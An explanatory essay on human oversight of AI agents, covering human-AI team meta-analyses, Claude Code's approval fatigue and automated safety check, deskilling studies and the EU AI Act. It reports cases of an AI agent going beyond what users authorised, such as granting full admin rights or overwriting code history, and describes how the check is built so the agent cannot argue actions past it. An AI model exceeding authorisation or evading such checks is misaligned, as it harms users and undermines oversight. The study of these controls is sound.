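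These studies measure what AI, or a better AI, adds to people's performance, so they can't show what people add to the AI's performance. Whether an employer keeps those people depends on that second half of complementarity.

### Whether older results still apply

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used AI that predated today's chatbots, and there were early signs that results were changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

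A larger meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same problem. It used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and included 420 papers. Human-AI teams did better than the person alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the problem isn't specific to older software. But *AutoAnalysis* included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, and the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of those in most published experiments.

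A more accurate AI leaves its human partner fewer mistakes to correct. If an AI gets 73 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a person who overrules it ten times could in principle raise the score to 83. If the AI gets 95 right, overruling it ten times can't raise the score, because even a person who catches all five mistakes also changes five right answers to wrong ones.

The average from any period is therefore a poor guide to the next, and whether the person or the AI is stronger at the task may be a more lasting one. On tasks where a computer can check the answer, AI is increasingly the stronger member, and a person with the final word will tend to lower the score. People are still better at some work that depends on judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom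 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), published the same month, found that none of six models did the research group Epoch AI's own tasks to the standard it expects of its employees. If the earlier pattern holds, a team should beat both of its members on these jobs, but neither set of tests included teams.

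### What an accuracy score leaves out

An experiment that tests whether a human-AI team decides better than either alone needs an answer key, and the experimenter who writes it decides what counts as good. This does little harm when the task is identifying birds, but it is more questionable in ChatBench, which marks people's answers to moral reasoning questions right or wrong in the same way as their answers to physics questions.

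If researchers score a human-AI team's medical decisions by survival, they can mistake a patient's values for human error. A patient might have to choose between a harsh treatment that gives her five more years and a mild one that gives her four. Scored by survival, the AI is right whenever it picks the harsh treatment, and a patient who overrules it loses the team a year. But if a year of harsh treatment is worth only 0.7 of an ordinary year to her, the harsh treatment is worth 3.5 ordinary years and the mild one 4, so overruling the AI was the better decision.

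Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) concluded that one member of a human-AI team would have done better alone, but this applies only to the kinds of performance the researchers had measured. They also accept that improving on the unaided person can be the right goal when the AI doesn't share human values.

Researchers can instead ask the people the decision is for. In the Collaborative Gym study, people mostly preferred the joint result to what the agent produced alone, so by their own standards their contribution had improved it, although satisfaction is an imperfect measure.

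Dividing the work may avoid much of the conflict. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better relative to their stronger member when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this doesn't prove that the division was the cause. With the work divided this way, the AI would estimate the patient's survival and side effects under each treatment, and she would choose. If doctors' re-reading really does make the results worse, a hospital could stop asking them to re-read every scan and still have them ask the patient about the biopsy.

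## Keeping people in the loop when attention, skill and time are short

"Human in the loop" can mean at least four different jobs, which vary in how much attention, skill and time they take. Doctors who stop re-reading scans but still ask patients about biopsies have given up one of these jobs and kept another. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to tidy up her customer records.

| Job | What she does | What it takes |
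|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Asks the agent to remove duplicate customers | A rough idea of what she wants |
| Approving a plan | Reads "merge all records that share an email address" and objects, because couples often share one | Knowledge of her customers and a few minutes |
| Approving each action | Answers yes or no to every command, including one that deletes 312 records | The skill to read commands, and attention that lasts through hundreds of them |
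| Watching and interrupting | Sees the agent start on the supplier list and stops it | Looking at the right moment |

The agent also learns more from some of these jobs than from others. When she objects to the plan, it learns something about her customers that it couldn't have worked out from her request. But it may learn nothing from her approval of the two-hundredth command, because she may not have read the command.

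### Who makes the decision

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that many systems described as "human-in-the-loop" are really "AI-in-the-loop", meaning that a person makes the decisions and the AI assists. Natarajan and colleagues keep the term "human-in-the-loop" for systems like a video recommender, which people can correct but which weighs their corrections and decides what to show. In their AI-in-the-loop example, a doctor prescribes steroid tablets for a diabetic patient's knee pain, and an AI suggests that she reconsider. The doctor would be treating the patient with or without the AI, and she decides how to respond. She may answer that relieving the pain matters more, or she may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription.

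Accuracy is a reasonable measure of a system that makes the decision itself. When a doctor decides with a system's help, the test also has to include what happens to the patient, because the doctor can misread a correct output and do harm. The two arrangements can also be combined. Natarajan and colleagues would automate the check for dangerous drug combinations, which is a well-defined task, but leave the diagnosis around it to the doctor.

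By this standard, the shop owner is in control when she sets the goal and rejects the plan. When she approves individual commands, the agent has already decided what to do next and she can only block it. Her veto is valuable if she uses it, so the next question is how often people veto commands.

### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the *approval fatigue* that followed, in which people who had to approve many mostly harmless actions stopped paying close attention. Users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

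The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless and useful. People may also reject a safe plan as a matter of taste. But many users were clearly tired of the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

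An experiment gives better evidence of whether people were reading permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

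An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and the share it stopped didn't fall as sessions went on. The check is a separate AI model that decides whether each risky-looking action may go ahead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first flagged. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check stopped Claude from granting a role with full administrative control.

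After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the person makes the decisions again. In August 2026, Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans.

### What the person added

Anthropic reports that the check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other cells in this table were calculated by subtraction.

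| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone caught 89.0% of commands, and adding people raised that to 89.6%, or 943 commands.

The testers caught fewer of the commands that got past the software check than their own success rate would suggest. If their misses had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16. They caught 6, although they stopped nearly 15% of the commands that the software also stopped. The commands that fooled the software were mostly hard for people too, so human review largely duplicated the software check.

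Anthropic sells the product, and it gains if customers let the agent run for longer. The testers also weren't working on their own code. Someone whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, though a developer with a deadline might read less. The planted commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted, so the study tested whether people notice an obvious hazard. It didn't test cases where a command is harmful only because this user never meant it.

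A person should have the most to add in those cases, and the check has trouble with them. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the change's recorded history. The person who typed the request knows best what it meant. Anthropic accepts that the check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

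Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the sessions.

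Asking people to review fewer actions could make better use of their attention. The earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about four in a thousand, and a person can read four requests with care. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that fewer interruptions would help, but they wouldn't be enough on their own, because even early in a session about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command.

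### Watching and interrupting

Many experienced users have already moved from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by how long they had been using Claude Code.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | about 5% | about 9% |

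A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy, with people giving up approval in advance and stepping in when something goes wrong. An outside report, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, describes the change less favourably, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran without an interruption.

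The rate also can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, or how many bad turns they let pass. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% changed the requirements.

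Watching an AI work is easy when its turns are short, and half of them last less than about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long in case something goes wrong.

The agent can also regain the person's attention by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, which is close to asking the person to approve a plan. These stops draw attention to where the agent is unsure, but they don't help when it is confident and wrong. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

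The study also covers agents that other companies have built on Claude. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where there is more to check. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

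Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the work and intervene. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment supports the case against requiring approval, because approving every action gave little protection. Ensuring that people can intervene is harder than it sounds, since they need skill and time as well as a stop button.

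### Losing the skill to object

People who rely on AI may become worse at spotting its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Four centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared procedures done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

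Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure didn't fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used similar software. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

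| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the trial found no sign that they had learned from it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be a habit of looking less carefully that fades once the software is gone. That would reassure a hospital that switches its AI off, but it would be less reassuring for human oversight, because people who supervise an AI work with it every day, as the Polish doctors did. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a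 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

Experiments on learning to program give clearer evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin, who randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn new material with or without AI. Those with AI saved no significant amount of time and scored 17% lower on a later test without it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 students, in which those with AI wrote better code, scoring 0.89 out of 1 compared with 0.69. But straight after the session, only 48% of those with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had handed in, compared with 85% of those who had worked alone. Someone who can't remember any of a program will find it harder to notice when a later change breaks it.

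AI doesn't always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. On a test taken afterward without AI, students who had been free to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, and a week later they scored 3.9 points higher. They had spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The gains lasted for students who had AI explain things but faded for those who had it write for them.

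How people use AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares the experiments and finds losses mainly among people who delegated the task or asked for solutions, while people who stayed engaged with the material tended to keep learning. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who stayed engaged may already have been more motivated or capable. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people working on fraction problems could type "answer?" and receive the solution. When they later worked without AI, they did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had it.

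An employer may not notice any of this, because the work looks fine. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people consistently did worse once the AI was removed than they had with it. A company that wants its staff to be able to overrule an AI would have to test them without it from time to time.

### When the work is too fast to follow

Even an attentive expert has limited time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. Someone who spent one minute reading each hour of that work would need more than seven years of full-time reading. Keeping up at that rate while the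 agents worked would take 167 people reading at a time, day and night.

Nobody had to do this, because a computer could check the finished proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis. If the same agents reorganised a hospital's patient records, people would have to make the important choices before the work began, or have the agents stop at each one.

Researchers could measure the limits of human supervision. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes testing people while varying the task, the speed of the work and the number of agents they supervise. It also raises the question of how easily people can take back control they have given up.

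Most work still moves slowly enough for people to take part. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. This is evidence that the company still needs people to get the work done, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful change, since a developer can steer an agent with one sentence and never read the code it returns.

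### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Most writing and coding assistants fall outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duty. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

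- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The list doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a deployer (the organisation using the system) could satisfy it by having people watch the system and interrupt it when needed.

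The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study, and they missed errors independently, together they would catch about 25%.

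Article 14 of the AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with 40 seconds per case will rely on the system no matter how well she understands the danger.

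The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) deals more directly with working conditions. It criticises the assumptions that overseers have the authority to decide, know what to do and have a workable way to override the system. It recommends giving them training, support and enough time for each review, and checking samples of decisions afterwards. It also warns against using overseers to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

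None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed them, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

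### The pressure to take people out

Oversight costs money, and for some jobs it achieves very little. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and an automated check is already running. If human reviewers add as much as they did in Anthropic's experiment, where they caught 6 more of 1,053 dangerous commands, they would stop one extra dangerous command for every 1.75 million requests they review. At five seconds a request, that takes about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although keener users may be more likely to switch it on.

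A company may be right to drop this kind of approval, but value alignment could suffer if it then applies the same calculation to approving goals and plans. Rejecting a plan also takes time, and counting dangerous commands or completed changes doesn't capture the benefit of a result closer to what someone wanted.

The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that tools that are meant to automate a job but fail to also make bad collaborators, because they interfere with human expertise and can undermine it. If a partly automated system depends on a person to step in during emergencies, it may erode the skills that person needs to do so.

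*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, partly because an outsider could hijack such an agent and use it to steal confidential information. This limit would keep some human control, but it gives a company no commercial reason to comply while its competitors don't.

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, try to give that reason. They accept that automation is sometimes the right choice, but deny that AI must develop towards replacing people. They blame the present direction partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science, which has no clear programme for building anything else, and they propose one.

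"White box" agents show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in partway through. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents had learned to produce only finished programs that no human could read. They argue that engineers would find such agents dystopian because engineers would have nothing to inspect or change. Much of law, medicine and science is in roughly that situation now. Programmers have left public records of every step in their work, but there are few such records of how lawyers build a case, so an agent learns mostly from the finished document.

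They also want agents that respond quickly. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would at best be delegating to them rather than having a conversation.

Visible steps help only if people look at them, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment had the dangerous command on their screens. Faster agents also give people more to look at. The high rejection rate for plans suggests people engage more with a few choices in plain language than with a complete record of the work, so a white-box agent would need to pick out the choices its user has views about.

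The same records could also be used to replace people. Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already rushing to collect data on how professionals work, often to automate that work. They hope the market will favor collaboration, and say a small but growing number of businesses are turning to it after disappointing attempts at full automation. Those businesses have a reason to keep people involved while the AI falls short on its own. If the AI becomes good enough to work alone, they will need another reason, such as customers who insist on having a say in the result.
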